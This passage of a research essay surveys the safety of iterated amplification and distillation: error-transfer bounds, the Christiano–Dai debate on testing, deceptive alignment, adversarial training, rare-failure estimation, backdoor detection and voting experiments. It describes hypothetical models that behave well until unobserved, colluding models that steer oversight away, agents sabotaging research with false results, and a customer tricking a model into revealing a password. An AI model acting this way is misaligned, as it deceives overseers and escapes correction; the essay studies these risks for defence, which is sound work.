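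Their protocols require a full specification of the computation at the start, whereas debaters can split claims as they go. They also cite a proof that no single-model method works for every computation that relies on a black box. The reason is much the same as in debate. If the result depends on every answer being right, the checker has to check them all.

In an induction, any of these protocols could help the team judge A[n+1]. They all treat human judgement as the standard of truth, so they cannot correct an error that people make consistently. They also extract only knowledge that a model can justify through questions people can answer. Barnes told AXRP that debate is bad at extracting other knowledge, such as a rule of thumb that a model relies on because it worked throughout training. To check the rule, the debaters might have to go through all the training data. If A[n+1] has learned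 to predict which overcharges the client will miss, it may have no argument to give, and the team could approve the bill.

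## Learning theory: what training transfers to the distilled model

Even an overseer that knew everything its model knew could judge only the model's behavior on training inputs. Learning theory studies what a model's performance on one set of examples implies about its performance on others. Its theorems give the distillation step reasonable support if S is an average-case property, but they do not establish it if S is a worst-case property. The methods proposed to fill that gap all need further assumptions.

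### How the teacher's errors pass to the student

Call the amplified team the teacher and A[n+1] the student. Suppose the teacher fails with probability ε on inputs from the training distribution D. Suppose also that, on average over D, the student's answers are within total variation distance δ of the teacher's. Their failure rates then differ by at most δ, so

P(student fails on D) ≤ ε + δ.

This δ is the error that distillation adds in the recurrence for the error rate. Now suppose the inputs change to a new distribution D′, under which no input is more than κ times as likely as it was under D. Each input's contribution to the failure rate grows by a factor of at most κ, so

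P(student fails on D′) ≤ κ(ε + δ).

For example, let ε be 0.1% and δ be 0.4%, so that the student fails on at most 0.5% of the client's messages in training. Suppose the student fails on exactly the fraudulent messages, which make up 0.5% of the mail. If a data leak raises their share to 10%, κ is 20 and the student fails 10% of the time, the most the bound allows. When κ reaches 200, the bound is 100%, which any student satisfies.

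A fraudster can make κ far larger by sending one message over and over. If D produces that message once in a billion draws, κ is a billion, and the bound is useful only if ε + δ is below one in a billion. If D never produces it, κ is infinite, and the student could match its teacher perfectly in training and still send the client's password every time it sees the message.

Designers can keep κ small for inputs they know about. If half of the training inputs are client messages and half are subquestions from H, κ is at most 2 for each source. But H asks each new model different questions, so training has to continue while the team uses the model.

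Engineers also have to infer δ from the training loss. A common choice is log loss, which is high when the student gives a low probability to the answer the teacher chose. The student's average log loss exceeds the lowest possible value by an amount called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. Pinsker's inequality gives

δ ≤ √(KL/2),

with logarithms to base e. To guarantee a δ of 1%, the excess loss must be at most 0.0002 per answer, and a δ of 0.1% requires an excess a hundred times smaller. The excess adds up over a long answer. If it is 0.001 per word, it comes to 0.5 over 500 words, and the inequality guarantees only that δ is at most 50%.

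A tighter bound holds if the teacher never fails on D. If the student fails with probability p, the KL is then at least −log(1 − p), which is never less than p. An excess loss of 0.0002 therefore limits the student's failure rate to 0.02%, while Pinsker's inequality limits it only to 1%. So low loss is much stronger evidence of safety when the teacher is very reliable.

In either case, engineers need to know the lowest possible loss, which depends on how much the teacher's answers vary. They could estimate that variation by asking the teacher the same questions many times, but the teacher is slow and expensive. Without such an estimate, a measured loss of 1.3 could be close to the minimum or far above it.

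### Mistakes in a long task

In many tasks, each action affects what the student sees next. Suppose the assistant books a trip in T = 100 steps, and engineers train it by behavioural cloning, in which the student learns to imitate recordings of the teacher. In situations the teacher reaches, the student makes the wrong choice at an average of ε = 0.1% of steps.

A student that buys a ticket for the wrong day is in a situation the teacher never reached, and its training gives no assurance about what it will do there. It may therefore make more than the 0.1 mistakes per trip one might expect. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell that the student can make as many as T²ε more mistakes than the teacher, which is 10 per trip here. The worst case occurs if the student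 errs at the first step 10% of the time, gets everything after that error wrong, and never errs at any other step the teacher reaches. Its error rate over the steps the teacher reaches still averages 0.1%.

This growth also occurs in less extreme cases. In an example by Kääriäinen that Ross and colleagues cite, a model predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. For the same T and ε, their formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes.

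The remedy is to train the student on the situations it gets itself into. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), first trains a student on the teacher's recordings. It then lets the student act, asks the teacher what it would have done in each situation the student reached, adds these answers to the data and trains again. This repeats many times. If the resulting student errs at a rate of ε in its own situations, its extra cost is at most

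uTε,

where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. If the teacher can recover quickly, u is about 1 and the bound is 0.1 mistakes per trip. If a wrong action can spoil the rest of the trip, u may be close to T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than that of cloning. No teacher can recover a password that the student has already sent to a stranger.

DAgger suits amplification in that the team can answer new questions during training. Training A on the subquestions that arise while the team uses A has much the same structure as DAgger. But each answer takes the team's time, and the number of training rounds that DAgger's guarantee requires grows roughly in proportion to uT.

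*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) found that cloning is often better than the T²ε bound suggests. The bound is correct for a given error rate per step, but the paper showed that training with log loss can limit a more useful quantity, the probability ρ that student and teacher disagree at least once during a trip. Both see the same situations until they first disagree, so ρ is the same whichever of them is in control, and errors do not compound. If a trip's total reward lies between 0 and R, the student's average reward is at most Rρ below the teacher's.

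Suppose the teacher always acts the same way in the same situation, and the student's network can represent |Π| different policies, including the teacher's. After training on N recorded trips, the student's expected loss is at most

8R log(2|Π|/γ)/N,

except with probability γ. The older analysis has an additional factor of T. For a trip of 100 steps, the new one reduces the number of recordings needed by a factor of about 100, apart from constants.

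| What training establishes | Bound on extra mistakes in 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.1% error per step, in the teacher's situations | 10 |
| 0.1% error per step, in the student's own situations, with u = 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% chance of any disagreement in the whole trip | 0.1 |

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. With the reward scaled to be comparable, the student did no worse on longer tasks, and in the game it did slightly better. The results for text generation were similar but less clear.

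Two of the theorem's assumptions are doubtful for amplification. The first is that the student can represent the teacher's policy exactly. A[n+1] is a fast model replacing a slow team, and there may be no setting of its weights that reproduces everything the team does. Foster and colleagues extended their main results to this case but left a thorough study for later. The second is that the teacher is deterministic, but people may answer the same question differently on different days. With a random teacher, the loss generally shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many recordings.

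The size of modern networks also weakens the guarantee. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 11 billion. With this crude count of policies, the bound stays above R until N passes about 90 billion trips. Networks usually learn from far less data than this count would require, but then the evidence for their reliability comes from tests rather than from the bound.

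### Repeating the test

None of these bounds rules out an input on which the student always fails. In a 2018 exchange with Dai, Christiano said he hoped to rule out such inputs by having the team test the student.

Christiano wanted every agent in the sequence to perform well on average and never to undermine its user's control, on any input. Dai pointed out that distillation might introduce a harmful tendency. The team would then have to detect it, but would be good at detection only on average, so it might miss an obscure tendency. He thought the induction needed a third property, that each agent can detect such violations in its successors, including violations of this third property. This property is much like S*, the safety property that covers successors.

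Christiano replied that the team's task would be to find an input on which the student behaves badly, if one exists. He argued that a team that is good at this on average will succeed with reasonably high probability, whatever its own worst-case behaviour. Dai answered with a counterexample in which the team is good at testing every student in some distribution except the one that engineers actually distil from it. The team's average performance is excellent, but it still approves a harmful successor.

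To rule this out, Christiano proposed that about half of Amplify(A)'s training tasks should be "Try to verify that the current agent is benign". The other half would train A to evaluate actions. A team that always failed on the current agent would then fail at half of its tasks, so it could not have a good average. His full argument had four steps:

1. If amplification works, the team can do a task that is "not too hard" as long as A can do certain subtasks, which are not too hard either.
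2. Since the subtasks are not too hard, some model of the kind that training can find does them well on average. Over a long sequence of subtasks, A will do almost as well as that model.
3. If the team keeps testing and A keeps training on the subtasks, A will therefore come to do them well on average, and so the team will test well on average.
4. The argument still holds while the agent under test changes, provided that a single model could do well throughout.

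Christiano thought average success was enough for this task. A team that fails 10% of the time misses the problem in 10% of its tests, which is very different from a student that fails on 10% of its inputs. The team can repeat the test, and six independent tests would all miss the problem only one time in a million. Christiano meant to use this repetition to turn an average-case guarantee into a worst-case one.

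Like voting, the calculation requires errors to be independent. If the team misses a flaw because it cannot interpret some part of the student's network, it will probably miss the flaw again on the sixth test. The team could therefore have a 90% success rate and still never find a particular flaw.

Dai also asked what "most" meant in Christiano's claim that the agent would be benign at most steps of training. If it meant 99%, a sequence of more than 100 steps could include a harmful agent. Christiano answered that once an agent seems acceptable, engineers can freeze it and test it for much longer. He added that a model may misbehave by chance on any given input, so developers would probably need to combine several copies anyway.

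The second step of the argument relies on a regret bound. Regret is the total amount by which a learner does worse than the best model in some comparison class. In the kind of bound they discussed, regret over T tasks is at most about

2√(K T log M),

where M is the number of models in the class and K reflects how many options the learner must try before it gets useful feedback. With K = 10 and log M = 1,000, average regret is at most 0.2 per task after a million tasks and 0.02 after 100 million. Dai worried that an enormous class of models would make the bound useless. Christiano replied that the size of the class appears only inside the logarithm, and that demonstrations by the team would reduce the need to try options at random.

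A regret bound does not limit when mistakes happen. Dai observed that if a model's regret so far is 1,000 below the limit, it could get the next 1,000 answers wrong without violating the bound. Christiano agreed and said engineers would have to run the test 1,001 times, which would probably still be a tiny part of training. But they would need to know how much more regret the bound allows, and he acknowledged that nobody knows the exact bound.

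The same problem arises when the inputs change after training. In principle, a model that had already made the mistakes its regret bound allows could make few more on any inputs. Christiano called this "extremely infeasible", since engineers would have to find every possible mistake first. A deployed model can perform arbitrarily badly until it receives new training data, which may come too late if the failure is catastrophic. Dai added that people might supply corrections far too slowly for AI systems that think much faster than people do. Christiano was fairly optimistic that the models trained directly on human answers would stay reliable if H's questions could be made simple enough.

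Christiano's choice of training tasks answers Dai's counterexample as Dai first stated it. The argument then depends on whether verifying the current agent is "not too hard". Christiano called finding a form of the task that meets this condition an open research problem, and said that simply asking the team for a harmful input would not work.

### A student with a different goal

Even with a safe teacher and a close match, training could produce the harmful agent that these tests look for. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) analyses models that are themselves optimisers, meaning that they search for ways to achieve some objective. Engineers choose the loss function, but the model's own objective may differ from it, a distinction Hubinger made central when he explained the paper on AXRP (2021). Inner alignment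 is the problem of making the model's objective agree with the loss function.

Suppose one student's goal is to do what the client wants, while another's is to get the team to approve its answers. If the team checks every answer in training and recognises every bad one, both students learn to answer the same way. The distance δ is zero for both, so log loss cannot distinguish them. Their answers differ when an input reveals that nobody is checking. Such an input never occurred in training, so κ is infinite and the transfer bound does not apply.

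A model can fail on unfamiliar inputs without having a goal of its own, as when an oddly worded email leads the assistant to book the wrong hotel. The inner alignment objection is that the student might instead fail competently, using everything it learned from the team to pursue a different goal. It might also behave well on purpose until it can get away with misbehaving, which is called deceptive alignment.

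*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) assesses amplification, debate, recursive reward modelling and other schemes separately on outer and inner alignment. For amplification, outer alignment roughly means that a perfect copy of the team would be safe, and inner alignment means that training produces a model with the intended aims. A proof of the amplification step addresses only outer alignment. Learning theory cannot establish how likely inner alignment is to fail, because many models fit the data and the likelihood depends on which of them training tends to find.

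### Training against an adversary

One response is to search for the student's failures and train on them. Hubinger's *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA* builds such a search into amplification. The model either answers a question or splits it into two subquestions. A second model, the adversary, predicts which subquestion the first model would answer worse. The procedure explores that subquestion further, with H's help where necessary, and accepts the model's own answer to the other. The procedure then trains both models on the results.

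This concentrates H's time on the most likely errors. It could also help people inspect a finished answer. If every question splits in two, 20 levels produce about a million final questions, but a perfect adversary would guide an inspector to an error in 20 choices.

Hubinger listed three ways the adversary could make safety worse. If either model becomes much stronger than the other, the search may stop working. If both have goals of their own, they could cooperate to make it extremely unlikely that the procedure ever consults H about some question. Even without cooperation, the adversary may be unable to produce the input that triggers a failure, such as the factors of RSA-2048. He considered the last two problems unsolved and did not present the scheme as a way to build an aligned system.

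Christiano's relaxed adversarial training tries to deal with inputs that nobody can produce. The adversary only has to describe a set of possible inputs, such as those that contain the factors of RSA-2048. The overseer then judges whether the model would behave unacceptably on an input that fits this description, called a pseudo-input, and training penalises the model if so. The rules have to exclude descriptions such as "an input that makes the model want to kill everyone", because they assume the model fails and so every model would be penalised.

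In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger formalised this idea with a penalty in which an amplified model inspects an unamplified version of itself. The amplified model must correctly predict what the unamplified one would do on inputs neither has seen. This again requires an overseer that has the model's knowledge.

The task may be easier than perfect imitation because the model need not give the right answer on every input. Christiano wanted it only to avoid irreversible failures, so it could keep a wide margin around dangerous actions. He hoped that a model could do this without becoming much larger, and that an overseer could tell whether it had succeeded. But the overseer still has to recognise a failure. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler discussed his group's attempt to train language models to avoid failures that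 no computer program could define.

### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

A search for failures may find none either because the student is safe or because the search is poor. Testing on random inputs puts an upper bound on the failure rate. If the student's failure rate is p, it passes N independent tests with probability (1 − p)^N, which is below 5% when p is more than about 3/N. So N tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, the team would have to judge about three billion answers without finding a failure.

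Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for methods that need fewer tests. They studied three small language models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was a model choosing a particular word or word fragment as its next output. They measured the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, then selected outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method had to estimate these probabilities from only 65,536 runs.

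Importance sampling methods draw inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output more common, then correct for the change. If an input is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution, each failure on it counts as a thousandth of a failure. This gives an unbiased estimate in principle, but the method has to find actual inputs that cause the failure, so it is at least as hard as an adversarial search.

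The other group, activation extrapolation, records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and extrapolates from them, so it does not need to find a failure. One version splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. If the parts are independent, 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and the method counts how many would cause the rare output.

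Both groups of methods did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because it could still work when finding a failing input is too hard. Developers could also train a model to reduce the estimated probability of failure. With importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training, whose benefits often do not carry over from one search method to another.

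Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, identified weaknesses in both groups of methods. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no failing input, so its estimate is zero. Recombining activations tends to overestimate the probability, because uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. Wu and Hilton had also adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

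Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of a rare event through a series of less rare ones. If a tenth of activations reach the first level, a tenth of those reach the second, and so on, then one in a billion reaches the ninth. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the method beat the best earlier one on two of the three models and roughly tied on the other. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Overestimates are usually preferable in a safety test, since an estimate that is too low may lead developers to release a dangerous model.

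In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability that the model responds to each test query with some harmful behaviour. They then look at how the largest of these probabilities grows as they add queries, and extrapolate to a larger number of users. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

All these methods estimate a failure rate for some distribution of inputs. That rate is still multiplied by κ when the inputs change, so even an accurate estimate of one in a billion offers little protection against someone who chooses the input. The first two studies also defined failure as a single output of a very small model, which is much easier to recognise than a misleading plan from an assistant more capable than H.

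### When a hidden trigger can be detected

Developers might not need to find the student's rare failures in advance if a monitor could recognise them as they happen. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) proves when this is possible for a simplified problem involving backdoors. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a particular input, called the trigger.

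They define a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a function f that answers yes or no, and a distribution of inputs. A random trigger is then drawn from that distribution. The attacker must produce a second function that differs from f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender receives either f with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which. The defender can examine the whole function it receives but cannot compare the two functions.

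If the defender has unlimited computing power, its chance of winning depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. With a VC dimension of d, the defender can win with probability at least 1 − 15dε. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, this bound is 98.5%. If ε is instead one in 1,000, some attacker can limit the defender to about 50%, no better than guessing.

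A rarer backdoor is easier to detect. The defender repeatedly learns a new function from a sample of the suspect function's answers. Each sample is small enough that it probably contains no input on which the attacker changed the answer. If most of the new functions disagree with the suspect function on the input being checked, the defender reports a backdoor. This is a form of distillation followed by a vote. It works because a function that differs from a normal one on almost no inputs has to be peculiar, and relearning tends to remove the peculiarity.

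The exact procedure takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues showed that an efficient defence exists for any efficiently learnable class of functions, but that for general programs of polynomial size, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. The proof of the second result relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, including that there is a way to scramble programs so that nobody can efficiently distinguish two scrambled programs with the same behaviour.

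For some classes, defence is much faster than learning. A decision tree answers a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a final node, called a leaf. If the tree has 1,000 leaves and the inputs are uniformly random, fewer than 1% of them reach a leaf more than 17 questions deep. The trigger for a sufficiently rare backdoor usually has to be deeper than that, so the defender only needs to check how deep the input goes. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reached its answer.

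Backdoors have been studied as an analogy for deceptive alignment. The original function corresponds to a cooperative student, the altered one to a deceptive student, and the trigger to an input on which the deceptive student stops cooperating. The analogy has an important flaw, because the attacker must use a random trigger, whereas a deceptive student could respond to whatever sign best distinguishes training from real use. A defence based on relearning might also fail, since a similar learning process produced the deceptive student in the first place.

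They thought a mechanistic defence was more promising, because it could look for the part of the network that detects training. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce the exact scrambling used in their proof, but it might produce networks that are hard to interpret in a less formal sense. Unlike the defender in the game, developers have access to the whole training process. It is an open question whether this access makes efficient detection possible in general.

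### Settling for low stakes

No method yet provides a worst-case guarantee, so developers could limit the student to a low-stakes setting, where no single error does irreversible harm. Average performance is what matters in that setting, and developers can keep it high by continuing to train the student on the inputs it receives in deployment.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use. Here the system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and the danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. The argument consists of four claims.

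**The agent has become good at the debate game.** Training rewards the agent for winning debates, but it can settle on a poor strategy if it never tries a better one. Buhl and colleagues therefore require guarantees that the agent explores enough alternatives during training. The agent could prevent this exploration by avoiding the strategies that training would reinforce.

**Being good at debate implies being mostly honest.** This claim depends on the debate theorems, including their conditions about stable arguments and reliable human judgement. It allows some dishonest answers, so an induction that needed a worst-case property would fail at this step.

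**The agent will not become much less honest in use.** Developers keep training the agent during deployment, so a change in its tasks also changes its training data. The argument then doesn't need to assume that κ stays small, but corrections take time. Suppose the overseer checks a random 1% of answers and recognises every bad one. If the agent suddenly starts giving only bad answers, it will give about 100 before a check catches one. If the overseer recognises only half of the bad answers it checks, the agent will give about 200.

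**The setting can tolerate some errors.** A company can repeat an experiment whose result looks wrong, but it cannot take back a secret that the agent has published. Small errors can also add up. In the discussion that included the exchange between Christiano and Dai, another participant objected that dividing a large task into small decisions protects against independent mistakes, but not against many mistakes in the same direction. A hundred experiments that each slightly exaggerate a new model's safety could persuade a company to release it, even though no single result would.

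These claims could support an induction with a weaker version of S, in which each agent is honest on average and works only where errors are recoverable. But A[n] helps to train A[n+1], so misleading advice could still reinforce itself, as it can when one model has both roles. Training a successor is therefore low-stakes only if developers can still discover the error by other means and return to an earlier model.

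## Experiments on amplification and on the full loop

The few experiments that have run amplification and distillation together over several rounds measured whether the model improved at its task, not whether it stayed safe. Most other experiments test one part of the induction, such as whether a vote among copies removes errors or whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Voting has worked extremely well on a task with a known procedure. The evidence is much less encouraging for voting on questions where models make the same mistakes, and for chains of overseers.

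### The first full loop

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues ran their loop on five puzzles. In one, a rule called a permutation moves each of 64 items to a new position, and A has to say where an item ends up after k moves. In the others, A evaluates a variable in a chain of definitions, adds up a function's values over a pattern of inputs, finds the length of the shortest route between two points in a network, or finds the root of a tree.

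The program that stood in for H could split each puzzle but did not solve it directly. For example, to find where an item would be after 20 moves, it asked A where the item would be after 10, then where an item in that position would be after 10 more. The system recorded how the program split questions and combined replies, and a separate model, H′, learned to imitate these decisions. H′ then answered many more questions with A's help, and A learned to predict the results. These steps ran in parallel, so A's training targets improved as A did.

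The loop solved all five puzzles. It took at most modestly more training steps than supervised learning from the correct answers, and about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while the loop consulted the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per puzzle. The loop needed so few consultations because most of A's training signal came from H′, the imitation of H. This weakens the safety argument, because A could learn mistakes from H′ that H never made.

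On the permutation puzzle, Christiano and colleagues saw errors pass from easy questions to hard ones. A was always less accurate than the team it imitated, and the team was slightly less accurate on each level of difficulty than A was on the level below. In a rough model, each distillation adds an error of δ and nothing corrects it. The program needs no help with two or three moves, so A's error there is δ. Each further level needs two answers from A, so the error grows to 3δ, 7δ, 15δ and then 31δ for 32 to 63 moves. Keeping that last error below 5% requires a δ of about 0.16% or less.

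The shortest-route puzzle included some error correction. When the program needs the next stop on a route, it queries A for one candidate and gets a second by either querying A again or picking a random neighbour. It checks that both are adjacent to the starting point, then uses A to judge which is closer to the goal. The random candidates let the team discover better routes than those A already proposes. Christiano and colleagues also had the team consult a running average of A's recent weights, because early runs suggested that this made training more stable. This is a mild form of Christiano's proposal that H consult an older copy.

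These results support both inductive steps for average accuracy, but they provide almost no evidence about benignness or corrigibility. The program has no wishes for A to work against, and A can fail only by giving a wrong answer. The designers also chose training questions that covered the subquestions, and tested A on questions of the same kind. Christiano and colleagues said that the experiments gave no information about whether people can split up real work.

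A later project used the same code to study mistakes by the overseer, H. The plan was to make H fail on purpose, measure whether the loop raised or lowered the failure rate, and then repeat the experiment with rewards in place of imitation. The reward version would have tested Christiano's suggestion that reward training removes random misjudgements without a separate voting step. The researcher ran first experiments with a very small model, then left the field in 2020.

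To study the part that the 2018 experiments left out, the research nonprofit Ought had people work on fragments of a problem without seeing the whole. These trials tested only amplification, since no model learned from the group's answers. They were exploratory and did not establish how much difficult work people can divide in this way. Ought later turned to building a research assistant based on language models.

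### Loops with language models

Language models can now split tasks themselves. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a single round of distillation in which a small model learned to do this from a much larger one. The researchers collected records of Qwen3-Coder-480B working through tasks with the help of further model calls, filtered them, and trained Qwen3-8B on each turn separately. After 300 training steps, the small model performed substantially better and more efficiently.

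Here the student learned how to delegate, whereas A in the 2018 loop learned only the team's answers and not how the team reached them. A model that still delegates after training produces subquestions that a person can inspect, which could make the model easier to supervise. But the teacher was far stronger than the student from the start, so the experiment does not show that a model can bootstrap itself.

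In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which a weak model labels the training data for a stronger one. The stronger model often ended up more accurate than the weak one. They also trained a series of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before. On chess puzzles, this worked better than training the largest model directly on the smallest model's labels. Each step in the series is a distillation, with no amplification between steps.

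Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, repeated the single-jump experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The students initially averaged 75.1% accuracy and their supervisors 79.2%. The students reached 82.5% after training on the supervisors' labels and 86.3% after training on correct answers. Students trained on the supervisors' labels still correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on correct answers got right.

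Learning theory bounds a student's failure rate by the teacher's failure rate plus the rate at which the student disagrees with the teacher. In these experiments, some of the disagreement corrected the teacher's failures instead of adding to them. This helps capability, but it is less clear that it helps safety. Goel and colleagues found that on new questions the student fell back more often on what it had believed before training. If its earlier tendencies were harmful, the same effect would weaken a good teacher's influence.

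The students gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy. A loop in which each model closely resembles the one before it might therefore gain less from this effect than one with more varied models.

*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) comes closer to a full loop over several rounds. Its model had to find a program that turns one string of characters into another. Such problems are easy to make by running a known program on a string, and an exact interpreter can check any proposed solution. The model trained on verified examples, without a stronger model or human judge.

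Each round raised the success rate, but the gains did not accelerate. In every training run, the original model overtook the trained one when both had enough attempts at each problem. For example, suppose the original model solves each of two problems on 1% of attempts. If training raises the first to 20% and lowers the second to zero, the average success rate on one attempt goes from 1% to 10%. But with 500 attempts at each, the original model solves both more than 98% of the time, while the trained one can solve only the first. The paper concludes that its loop made rare solutions more common but did not find new ones.

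This counts against assuming that a loop will keep improving, but only for this form of amplification, which does not split problems into parts. The experiment also avoids the main difficulty of the safety argument, because the interpreter supplies an outside standard in every round, much as the rules of Go do.

### A million steps without an error

The most impressive result for amplification involves no training. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Separate calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, chose each move. Each prompt contained only the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model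 returned the next move and the resulting position.

For each move, the system collected answers until one led every other by k votes. Let p be the probability that a call gives the right answer, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong answers are identical. The right answer then wins with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Calls that gave short answers were wrong about once in 1,000 moves. At that rate, a run without voting would contain about 1,000 errors. The formula gives a run about a 35% chance of being free of errors with k = 2, and about 99.9% with k = 3. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3, and the system made every move correctly.

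The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs few extra votes per move. But this depends on each call producing only one move. If a call must produce many moves, two calls rarely agree on all of them, and the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call. The result supports Christiano's idea of alternating small pieces of work with error correction.

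Errors on the same move were mostly, but not fully, independent. In two runs over 10,000 randomly chosen moves, no move went wrong both times. But over the whole puzzle, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than chance would predict, especially when the system repaired badly formatted answers. Answers over about 700 tokens (words or word fragments) were wrong roughly 10% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the shared errors by discarding any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Even with this filter, one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

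This task is favourable in several ways. The correct procedure is well known, and the prompt included it. Each move has exactly one right answer, so good copies agree without discussion, and no call has an incentive to mislead. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to devise one, and they tested only the first. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers with a version that also votes on how to split a task.

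One bad step can make the whole task fail. Suppose calls choose the same wrong move 60% of the time in one position. With k = 3, the right move wins there only 23% of the time, and a larger k lowers that chance further. A million-step task succeeds only if it contains almost no steps of this kind. Having so few is plausible when the task is moving disks, but much less so when it is deciding what a client wants.

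Meyerson and colleagues suggest that small steps could also improve safety, because each call receives little of the task and developers can restrict what it does. The experiment did not test this, and Langlois's objection still applies, because harmless pieces can combine into a harmful computation.

### Mistakes that models share

Voting can correct occasional mistakes, but not a gap in knowledge that every voter shares. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models choose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time, while random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. In a second collection of 349 models and 12,032 questions, such pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

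Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy and takes into account the probabilities each model gives to its answers. If the trend continues, replacing copies of one model with several different models will help less as the models improve.

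These agreement rates describe only cases in which both models are already wrong, so they are not the share of common failures, c, in the recurrence for the error rate. When two of three voters are wrong, their answer wins if they agree; otherwise the vote is tied and the system can ask again. At the 60% rate, a wrong answer would win more than half of such votes.

Other experiments measured how often models fail on the same questions. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested got the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions wrong. If each model had independently missed 70% of the questions, the chance of finding at least one such question would have been about 2%. Some questions are harder than others, and a few may have a faulty answer key, but voting cannot distinguish those questions from the rest. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a vote among 15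 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote could not identify which model that was.

With ten questions per round, the recurrence requires fewer than 10% of failures to be shared by all copies. The Towers of Hanoi calls probably met this condition, but models answering difficult factual questions probably do not. Copies of one model should share more of their failures than the different models in these studies. The studies cover multiple-choice questions and ratings of job applicants, so they do not show how often copies would share a harmful intention. Voting would not remove a goal that training put into the weights, though, because every copy would have it.

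Shared mistakes also affect the team's judgement of a new model. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates less accurate models, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. It underrates more accurate models, because it marks down correct answers to questions it gets wrong. In one of Goel and colleagues' comparisons, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. In a loop, the team judges a model that learned from it, so this bias would tend to leave their shared errors uncorrected.

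In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2026) measured how well repeated checking works when some bad answers are more convincing than others. They used two situations in which a model often failed. In one, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, and GPT-4o mini answered incorrectly 62 times out of 100. In the other, a customer tricked an older model into revealing a password in 11 of 50 attempts. Six checkers from the same generation of models voted on each response, and the system tried again unless at least four approved.

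Among 1,000 accepted responses in each situation, wrong mathematical answers fell to 15.6% and leaked passwords to 3.2%. A simple estimate, which gives every bad response the same chance of approval, had predicted 15.5% and 2.2%. An estimate that allows for differences between bad responses had predicted 17.2% and 4.2%.

The two estimates diverge much more as the number of checkers grows. For the mathematics problem, 50 times the original resources would reduce failures to one in a trillion under the simple estimate, while the other estimate requires about 109 times. Average approval rates can mislead because some bad responses are more convincing than others. Suppose a checker has a 10% chance of approving each of 90% of bad responses, and a 90% chance of approving each of the more convincing 10%. The average approval rate is 18%, which implies that about one bad response in 5,000 would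 get five approvals in a row. But about 6% would, nearly all of them from the more convincing group.

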